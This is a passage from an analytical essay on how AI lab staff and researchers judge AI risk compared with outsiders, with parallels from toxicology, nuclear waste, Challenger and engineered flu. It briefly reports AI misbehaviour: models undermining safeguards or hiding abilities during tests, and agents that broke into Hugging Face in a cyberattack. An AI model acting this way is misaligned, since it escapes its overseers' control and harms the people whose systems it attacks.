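Others at OpenAI have been blunter, though they haven't given figures either. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible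 loss of control in the very near term. He also wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Comparing that forecast with Hubinger's 10% requires knowing how likely he thinks the condition is.

Some leaders say nothing publicly about the danger. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not. Neither the Chinese company DeepSeek nor its leaders discussed them. The Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so the company's silence is not evidence that its engineers are unworried.

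### Why they give these warnings

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Strict regulation could also protect the companies already in the lead.

There are reasons to doubt that the warnings are marketing. Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers express fear privately but moderate their language for the press, whereas marketing would make them sound more afraid in public. He is only one witness, but the employees who confided in Gladstone's researchers in 2024 did so anonymously, so they had no customers or investors to impress. Coxon also had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because he left two months before he would have received his shares (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).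 Altman's 2015 warning came before he had an AI company to promote.

The timing may also have a legal explanation. Companies must publish the risks they face before they sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that these could include existential risks. A company about to go public therefore has a reason to acknowledge even remote dangers, although this can hardly explain an employee's post on social media.

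So marketing is a poor explanation for the individual statements, but a better one for what the companies themselves endorse. OpenAI supported "Pacing the Frontier" and also signed a letter dated 24 July that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two positions are awkward to combine, because nobody can easily recall such a model after its release. Each makes sense as a move in a negotiation with Washington, where a company can use its employees' fears strategically even if those fears are real.

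Social pressure could also have inflated the number of signatures. In June 2024, an open letter in which staff asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees (New York Post, 2024). The letter that the companies endorsed drew a hundred times as many. Approval from company leaders probably helped, though two years of rapid progress and a milder request must have helped as well.

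But employees also sign in large numbers without their employers' approval. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their own employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That is more than the 521 from those two companies on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". The pressure to sign at Anthropic can't have been very strong either, since about nine in ten employees had not signed by the first evening. Conformity is an especially poor explanation for the 267 anonymous signatories, who gained no public credit for agreeing with their bosses. They may have been wary of strangers online, future employers or their own managers, but the list doesn't show which.

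Sincere belief remains the best explanation for what most of the named individuals say. Sincere people would say similar things in private, keep saying them when it costs them money, and become more alarmed when something alarming happens, and there are examples of all three. However, sincere people can still share the same mistake. If leaders encourage staff to think about recursive self-improvement and everyone hears the same arguments at work, a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

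Self-selection is the biggest obstacle to generalising from these statements, even if they are sincere. Employees who speak up are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and many are likely to work on safety. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, while Coxon, who worked on training models, spoke out as he left. Even if every signatory at Anthropic shared Hubinger's estimate, the share of all its staff who do could be anything from about 10% to 100%. The majority who stayed silent are not necessarily unworried, since confidentiality agreements may have kept some of them from speaking.

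## Do researchers see the danger in their own work or in what others do?

AI researchers often see the danger of AI in what other people will do with it. In their own papers, many write that there is no risk to discuss, or that any risk applies to the field as a whole. Yet most of them also think that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on the question. A team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in firms or the public sector. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the number of people who started the questionnaire.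 The analysed responses came from only 4.3% of those invited, so the sample probably over-represents people with a special interest in the subject.

### What worries them most

Grace and colleagues had asked researchers for probabilities. The UCL team thought that such questions hide how much researchers differ, so it asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. It then sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, placing some answers in more than one.

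Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. All four problems arise when people other than the developers use the technology. The team contrasts these with "reflexive" worries about the technology itself or the people who develop it.

| Worries about use | Share | Reflexive worries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Hype | 5.1% |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Poor performance | 4.0% |
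| Overuse | 3.3% | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Systems nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| | | Profit motives | 3.2% |
| | | Training data | 1.1% |

The team describes the reflexive worries as less common, but the difference is small. The shares on the left add up to about 27% and those on the right to about 21%. Some answers are counted twice in both totals. The right-hand list leaves out biased systems (4.5%), failures of alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%), which concern the technology at least as much as its users. If they are added to the right-hand list, worries about the technology and its makers probably outnumber worries about its users.

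The answers about misuse are also vague. Karanam, the team's main coder of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said who would misuse AI or how. One answer in the "malicious use" category listed "profit-hungry corporations" beside armed forces, so the category includes some complaints about AI's makers.

Researchers who complain about AI's makers, however, may not be worried about their own work. A university researcher who fears the power of a few large companies is worried about what others do, as is one who fears criminals. The team asked about AI in general, so the answers can't show how many respondents had their own research in mind.

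### Differences between firms and universities

Researchers in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% in universities.

Companies build and run the data centres, but their researchers' silence about the environment is only weak evidence of a blind spot. Only 1.3% of all respondents named the environment, and the team counted worries about electricity and water in a separate category, for which it reports no difference between sectors. There are about 50 categories to compare, so two or three would differ at the usual threshold by chance alone. The paper also prints the same p-value, 0.00002, for hype, for the environment and for an unrelated comparison about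 privacy, which suggests a copying error.

The worry about hype is ambiguous, because people can exaggerate either the dangers of AI or its benefits. If company staff meant the dangers, their answers fit with their view that the public worries too much, and with the greater trust in companies that Pew Research Center found among company experts. Their worry about jobs, however, suggests that they see some danger in their own work, because their products might cause that harm. Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk, which is consistent with the equal medians in the AI Impacts survey.

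If industry researchers were blaming users to protect themselves, they should name misuse more often than academics do. The paper mentions no such gap, but it doesn't report the shares for each sector.

### Who should answer for the harm?

Two thirds of the respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should be accountable for what those systems do. The result surprised the UCL team, because developers of other technologies have often passed responsibility to users. The team still sees some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which researchers take responsibility for the research itself and leave responsibility for its uses to the rest of society. But it says researchers do not seem to regard the technology as morally neutral.

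The two findings are compatible. A researcher can believe that misuse by others is the main danger and also that the makers of AI should answer for weak safeguards. On that view, fear of misuse is a reason to hold makers to a higher standard, since they are the ones who can put safeguards in place.

Respondents may also have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean somebody else. A professor who publishes a faster way to train a model may think of OpenAI as the creator and of herself as a scientist, so she could agree with the statement without applying it to herself. The team doesn't report the answers by sector. Such a breakdown would help because a product engineer at a frontier company would find it much harder to read the statement as about other people.

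The accountability result is evidence against the view that researchers think makers owe nothing once a product is out. But each researcher could still see her own work as pure research and think of the makers as other people who come later. A better survey question would be whether respondents themselves should answer for what others did with their most recent paper or product.

### What researchers write about their own papers

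Since 2020, conferences have asked researchers a question close to this one. Before then, authors rarely raised the subject. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. In an early version of the study, they called open consideration of benefits or harms to society "extremely rare". *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the same research, points out that authors write papers to win reviewers' approval. This supports a cautious reading in which silence about harm reflects what the field rewarded, and authors may have had private doubts.

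In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". Authors used words for "positive" more often than words for "negative" (4.6 times per statement against 3.6), though the team calls this a crude measure.

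This is one of the few studies of the subject that compare employers. Papers written entirely by academics opted out 11% of the time, and papers written entirely in industry 7% of the time. Only eight industry papers opted out, so the gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that company researchers are more evasive. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, though a company can write at length about risk and still go ahead.

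In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of these statements. Some statements described only benefits. Others listed benefits and added a short warning near the end that a malicious person could misuse the work. In 24% of the statements, the researchers indicated who should deal with possible harm. They sometimes named researchers, including themselves, and sometimes practitioners, companies or policymakers.

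NeurIPS made the statement optional in 2021 and asked authors to concentrate on negative effects. About a third of papers included one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, analysed a random sample of 231:

| What the authors wrote | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Malicious people could use the work | 14% |
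| Harm could come from applying the work wrongly | 18% |
| Theoretical work has no effect on society | 8% |
| A way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| A way to reduce the harm, already carried out | 2% |

Most statements did not blame malicious or careless users. It is more troubling that only five of the 231 papers (last row) had done anything about the harm they described. When authors said who should address the harm, they often named practitioners, the rest of their subfield or future research. Liu and colleagues worry that writing these statements can backfire, because authors who describe harms beyond their control may become more convinced that the harms are not their responsibility.

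The argument that a risk is common to a whole subfield is often partly true. One paper on clustering (sorting data into groups) said that all such methods can raise problems of fairness and privacy, and that its own method added no new ones. Some of the ethics reviewers reasoned the same way. One thought that the possible misuse of an image generator was no reason to reject a paper, partly because the concern wasn't unique to that kind of system. If every paper in a subfield passes on those grounds, each can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk, even though the subfield as a whole adds a great deal.

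### Has this changed since 2021?

The newest evidence suggests that many authors still dismiss the risks of their own work. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology. They report that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks when answering the compulsory question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"

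That description is too strong, because the form asked whether the paper *discussed* risks, and an author can answer "no" without believing the work has no risks. The study counts 223 "no" answers among the 1,809 papers in the main part of the conference, or about 12%. Most of the 53% therefore seem to have ticked "not applicable", which is closer to a denial but may also be the quickest way through a 23-question form. Carelessness was common, since 15.5% of these checklists contained at least one contradiction. But some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations, so the share who actually discussed risks to other people is probably below 47%.

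Two papers from 2026 contain examples of such answers at NeurIPS, which now also uses a checklist, though they may not be representative. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026), on simulating rare events from little data, contains the answer "There is no societal impact of the work performed." That is hard to believe, because if people used such simulations to prepare for extreme events, accurate results would help them and errors could hurt them.

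*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a more thoughtful answer. It chooses "not applicable" but explains that its method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shares "the many risks of advancing AI", none of them specific to the work. The researchers saw the danger but didn't think it was theirs to discuss. The form makes this easy because its guidance expects many papers to be foundational and asks authors to point out harmful uses only where there is a direct path to them.

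We can learn little about frontier companies from this evidence. They often release their most capable systems without a conference paper, and Jinnath and Zhao could not obtain the checklists for EMNLP's industry track.

### Why they put the question off

A short answer on a form can't show how much thought an author gave to harm. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so as a regular part of their research, even though 18 had already seen their own work have such consequences.

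The researchers interviewed set the question aside in four ways. Some left it to other people, such as policymakers. Some relied on the ethics boards that approve experiments on people, although US rules bar those boards from considering effects on society at large. Others cited their good intentions. One said her research was designed to reduce an existing problem, so it made no sense to worry about negative consequences. Finally, many thought their work was too obscure or too early to matter, but none could say at what stage it would begin to matter.

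The last of these beliefs can suddenly prove wrong. One participant had released a demonstration of a language system, expecting the usual handful of visitors. People sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it misbehave, and the participant spent nights repairing it and answering critics.

Some of the researchers' reasons for not discussing the risks of their own work are better than others. Participants said they had no method for predicting consequences, and universities reward fast publication. A doctoral student who spends a month imagining misuse gets nothing for it and may well be wrong. These obstacles would also keep a researcher silent who had no wish to avoid blame, so motivated reasoning explains at most part of the silence. Good intentions are a worse excuse, because they don't affect what other people can do with a result.

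The belief that one's own work is sound is also common outside AI. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden, across all academic fields. About 44% rated themselves better than their colleagues at following good research practice, and only about 1% rated themselves worse. Nearly all of them can't be at least as good as their typical colleague, so many must overrate themselves. They also tended to rate their own field above others, most strongly in medicine.

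The Swedish study was about good research practice, such as reporting results honestly, rather than foreseeing harm to society, so it doesn't show that researchers underestimate the dangers of their inventions. But every field in the study had researchers who thought they and their colleagues were unusually careful, and people who think that have less reason to look for danger in their own laboratories.

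### How companies order the threats

Companies' documents show some of their decisions about which dangers to test for first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed three kinds of capability that the company would track most closely: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two mainly concern what a malicious user could do with a model. A second list, for further research, included several ways a model might itself escape control, such as undermining safeguards or hiding its abilities during tests.

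This order doesn't prove that OpenAI thought its own models' failures less serious. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is easier than testing whether it would deceive its makers, and the framework also called for safeguards against a misaligned model. The categories also overlap. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without any malicious user when they broke into Hugging Face. Someone who thought of cybersecurity only as protection against such users would have missed that risk.

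In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published in January 2026, Dario Amodei first discussed the danger that AI systems might act against human wishes, and drew some of his evidence from tests of Anthropic's own Claude models. He then turned to terrorists and to governments that might use AI to seize power. He listed the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last among those who might seize power, though he admitted that it was awkward for him, as the head of an AI company, to include them.

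Amodei's essay shows that AI companies don't always put outside threats first. It also shows that a leader can be frank about the technology and still rank his own organisation low among those to fear. He may be right about that ranking, since a large authoritarian state has an army and a police force and Anthropic has neither. But he has an obvious interest in the answer, so readers need reasons for it that someone outside the company could check.

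### When outside threats really are larger

Researchers who see the danger in what others do may be right. Far more people use AI than build it, and some users are criminals. Most papers also have little effect on anyone. A researcher who wrote pages about the dangers of a small improvement to a clustering method would waste her readers' time.

The UCL survey contains some evidence for this reply. The team gave researchers a list of possible harms that the UK's Office for National Statistics had already put to the British public. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Most members of the public have no AI career to protect, so the researchers' concern about disinformation and cybercrime is unlikely to be just an excuse. Nor did either group spare the makers, since AI companies are among those that use data without consent.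 (The two groups may of course have read the same news.)

Researchers and the British public disagreed much more about the overall balance of risks and benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. If researchers' interests distort their judgement, they are more likely to distort their view of this balance than their view of which harms to fear. Researchers' greater knowledge of the benefits could also explain the gap.

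AI developers can contribute to harm that other people commit. Suppose a company releases a tool for imitating voices, and losses from telephone fraud rise from $10 million to $14 million a year as a result. Criminals commit all of the fraud, but the company's contribution is $4 million, because losses would fall by that much if it withdrew the tool. A researcher there could correctly say that most telephone fraud has nothing to do with her work, but she would be wrong to leave out the $4 million just because someone else makes the calls.

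A smaller threat sometimes also needs a researcher's attention more than a larger one. Police forces, governments and journalists can all study criminals and hostile states, but very few people outside a company can examine its model before release. If the company's staff focus on threats from outside, the model's flaws may go unnoticed until the public finds them.

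## How have scientists in other fields judged hazards they helped create?

In several older fields, scientists whose employers had a stake in a hazard judged it to be smaller than other scientists did. Survey researchers have compared risk judgments by employer among toxicologists and among nuclear scientists, but hardly anyone has done this for frontier AI researchers. In the disputes over the space shuttle and an engineered flu virus, insiders also gave probabilities, so outsiders could check how the insiders had arrived at them.

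### Toxicologists in three countries

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. Much of their evidence comes from animals given large doses, and they have to judge what that evidence means for people. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and received 170 replies. Slovic and others later repeated much of the survey in Canada (150 replies) and Britain (312 replies).

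All three surveys included the statement that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) gives the American and Canadian answers, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) gives the British ones.

| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
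|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least in every country. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities has a margin of error of about 20 points. The British gap of 10 points has a margin of about 13. Neither gap would be convincing alone, but chance is less likely to have produced a gap in the same direction in all three countries.

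The same surveys included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 36.9% of academics. When the statement specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose by 2 in universities. In Canada it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 in universities. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe the same reversal in *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of the American study. Industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than others in animal tests in general, but less when a test found cancer.

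Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could differences in experience. Very large doses can cause cancer through effects that small doses don't have, and 85.5% of all the British toxicologists agreed that, for this reason, animal studies overestimate the risk to humans. Toxicologists in industry do more product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms.

Government toxicologists help separate the two explanations because many of them assess chemicals but don't sell any. In the United States and Canada, they answered much as academics did. In Britain, their agreement fell by 15 points when the statement mentioned cancer, which puts them between the other two groups. Experience with testing may therefore explain part of the British gap, but it doesn't explain the American one well.

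British academics also rated many hazards higher than industry toxicologists did. For six of the 29 hazards, they were over 15 points more likely to call the risk moderate or high. Three of the six were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, which industry has an obvious interest in. The others were alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, which most of these toxicologists' employers had little to do with. Pesticides in food were not among the six, although a chemical company would have good reason to play down their risk. Industry may simply attract people who worry less about risk in general.

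The academic group also had a higher share of women (38.1% against 22.9%), and women gave higher ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. But this can explain only a little of the gap. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, this difference would produce a gap of 3 points.

Neil and colleagues call the employer gap an "affiliation bias" and think it comes from scientific ambiguity. In the later surveys, Slovic's team gave the Canadian and British toxicologists a table of results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical. Only eight people in each country agreed with the majority of an official US panel about all four studies. With that much room for judgement, an employer could influence a conclusion without anyone making an obvious mistake.

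For *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (1998), Mertz, Slovic and Purchase questioned 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole, but their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government. Government toxicologists have no products to defend, so profit can't be the whole explanation for this similarity.

### Nuclear waste

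The toxicology comparisons don't adjust for training, which could explain much of the difference between employers. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) did adjust for it in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, a study of nuclear waste that compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Employer also mattered independently of field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

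Federal and state employees differed, and each group tended to hold the view that suited its employer, although none of them worked for a business. Federal facilities produced and handled nuclear materials, while the states had to live with the sites. Selection could also produce this pattern, if people comfortable with nuclear technology were more willing to take federal jobs.

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, describe what appears to be the same sample. It consisted of members of a national scientific association who lived in Colorado or New Mexico. At least two thirds of those contacted in each state replied, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey. About 31% of the scientists thought that the temporary storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" risk or "a lot" of risk, compared with 59% of the public and 36% of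 business association members. Barke and Jenkins-Smith therefore found differences between employers within a relatively unworried group. Those differences were statistically significant, but with a thousand respondents even a small difference can be significant.

### The space shuttle

Unlike surveys such as these, the history of the space shuttle can show which group was right. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose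 only one.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. Engineers who said 1 in 100 would have expected one or two losses. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

The managers could have made a better estimate at the time. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets might reach a failure rate of 1 in 50, and very carefully built ones slightly better than 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

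He also collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate of the risk from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the faults that engineers knew about but hadn't fixed. His figure is close to the Marshall engineers' and 200 times management's.

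Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The Rocketdyne engineers probably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was about a thirtieth of the Marshall engineers'. The four estimates rise steadily as the source's stake in the programme falls, and are much less closely related to how near the source was to the hardware. However, these are only four figures, and Feynman obtained some of them in informal interviews after the accident, when hindsight may have made people more pessimistic.

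Feynman also showed how officials convinced themselves that the rockets were safe. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as it took to make a seal fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. As Feynman pointed out, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

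He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would be guarded reporting, and the second could involve motivated reasoning as well as ignorance. His evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### The engineered flu virus

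A later dispute, over research on the H5N1 bird flu virus, shows how one insider reached a very low estimate of the risk. The virus has killed around 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. Two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus to spread more easily between mammals and tested it on ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations health authorities should watch for. *COVID-19 and the Gain of Function Debates* recounts that an outcry led flu researchers to announce a 60-day pause in such work in 2012, and that the pause lasted more than eight months.

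Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, estimated that each laboratory doing research of this kind had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with a calculation for his own laboratory. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, gives his result as one pandemic every 33 billion years.

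Each side multiplied the chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection in the laboratory, per year | at least 1 in 500 | about 1 in a million |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5% to 60% | about 0.003% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion |

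(The 0.003% follows from Fouchier's other two numbers.) The final results differ by a factor of at least 3 million. Fouchier's estimate is about 2,000 times lower for the chance of infection and about 1,700 to 20,000 times lower for the chance of spread.

#### The chance of infection

Both sides started from the same US accident records for 2004 to 2010. According to *Containing the Accidental Laboratory Escape of Potential Pandemic Influenza Viruses*, laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous organisms, 11 of which led to infections. Nobody died and none of the infections spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of precaution, to estimate an infection rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

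Fouchier counted only viral infections and found none in 2,044 laboratory-years, so he put the rate below 1 in 2,044. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that this is a statistical mistake. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*, which here is about 0.15%. Fouchier's count therefore can't rule out a rate close to the one his critics used. The 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories that worked only on bacteria, where no one could have caught a virus.

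Fouchier then calculated a rate of less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided it by at least 10 because his laboratory takes more than the standard precautions, and he argued that vaccines and antiviral drugs lower the risk further. Klotz (2015), another critic, gives Fouchier's final figure as 1 in 10 million per worker per year, or 1 in a million for a laboratory with ten workers.

Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that the extra precautions justify some reduction in the estimated risk, but call the factor of 10 arbitrary. They also argue that Fouchier counts vaccination twice, because many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines or prompt treatment. They cite laboratories at a US research institute that had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That rate is 100,000 times Fouchier's figure, though the institute's laboratories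 handled other organisms.

#### The chance of spread

Fouchier divided the chance of spread by 100 for vaccines and drugs and by another 100 for quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not object to counting these measures, but they calculated from clinical studies that vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker only about 5 to 8 times less infectious. They found no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine.

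Multiplying such factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but several of them depend on someone noticing the infection. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed until it has spread, drugs and quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20, however well they work in the other 19 cases. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated. Precautions in the original laboratory would not have protected the people who received it.

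Fouchier also argued that his viruses would probably spread less well among humans than ordinary flu does, because they had adapted to ferrets. That may be true, but he had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the experiments relied on ferrets to indicate what might happen in people. Fouchier denied that his argument reduced the benefits of the research, but Lipsitch and Inglesby have the better case. If ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people, the virus is less dangerous but the research is also less useful.

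#### An independent estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby also had a position to defend, as they had already argued publicly that the research was too risky. The US government hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make an independent assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that each year there was a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of an accident in this type of research in the United States causing a global pandemic.

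Gryphon's estimate covers all the relevant American laboratories. If there were ten, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give a combined risk of about 0.1% to 1% a year, and Fouchier's would give 1 in 3.3 billion. Gryphon's independent estimate is therefore mostly lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's but more than 60,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Some of the gap with Fouchier's is justified because he was describing one unusually careful laboratory, but it is hard to believe that better masks, vaccines and training account for all of it.

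Gryphon's estimate is not definitive either. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of Gryphon's assessors, Ritterson and Casagrande, called for basic research into laboratory accidents. *Modeling the Effects of Routine Screening for Accidental Lab-Acquired Infections* (2026) lists three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories, in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004.

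Most life scientists have never worked on anything like Fouchier's virus. In 2009 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey of nearly 2,000 life scientists about dual-use research, which is legitimate work that others could misuse. On average, respondents put the chance of a bioterrorist attack in the United States within five years at 35%, and about 15% had changed how they worked because of such concerns. The response rate was low, so people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer, yet most respondents had changed nothing. Someone can think an attack likely and still correctly believe that her own research would not help the attackers.

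### How small is small enough?

Insiders can also go wrong by accepting a risk too readily, even if they estimate it correctly. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued that this was practically impossible, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

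One group calculated from such evidence that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million, and treated this as reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With 6 billion people on Earth, a chance of 2 in 100 million means an expected 120 deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, society should require the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in a thousand million million per year, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

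Kent argued that the physicists had no good basis for deciding, on everyone else's behalf, that an upper limit on the risk was low enough. Their expertise helped them calculate the chance of a disaster, but it didn't help them decide what chance the rest of the world should accept. His argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, since an upper limit is not an estimate of the risk and the physicists' main argument for safety was theoretical.

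### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general pattern for such disagreements in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers made nuclear missiles more accurate. People who produce the knowledge behind a technology have doubts because they see its weak points. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but learn about it second-hand are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the institution or prefer a rival technology are the least certain. Uncertainty plotted against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

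Challenger fits the certainty trough fairly well. The Marshall engineers had doubts, the managers had few and the independent engineer had the most. But the Rocketdyne engineers should have been among the most doubtful, and only the managers were more confident. The chemical industry doesn't fit well, since its managers and toxicologists held similar views. The flu dispute contradicts the idea outright, because Fouchier made the virus and was by far the most confident person in the argument. (The comparison is imperfect, because MacKenzie was writing about certainty and these cases mostly concern how high people put a risk.)

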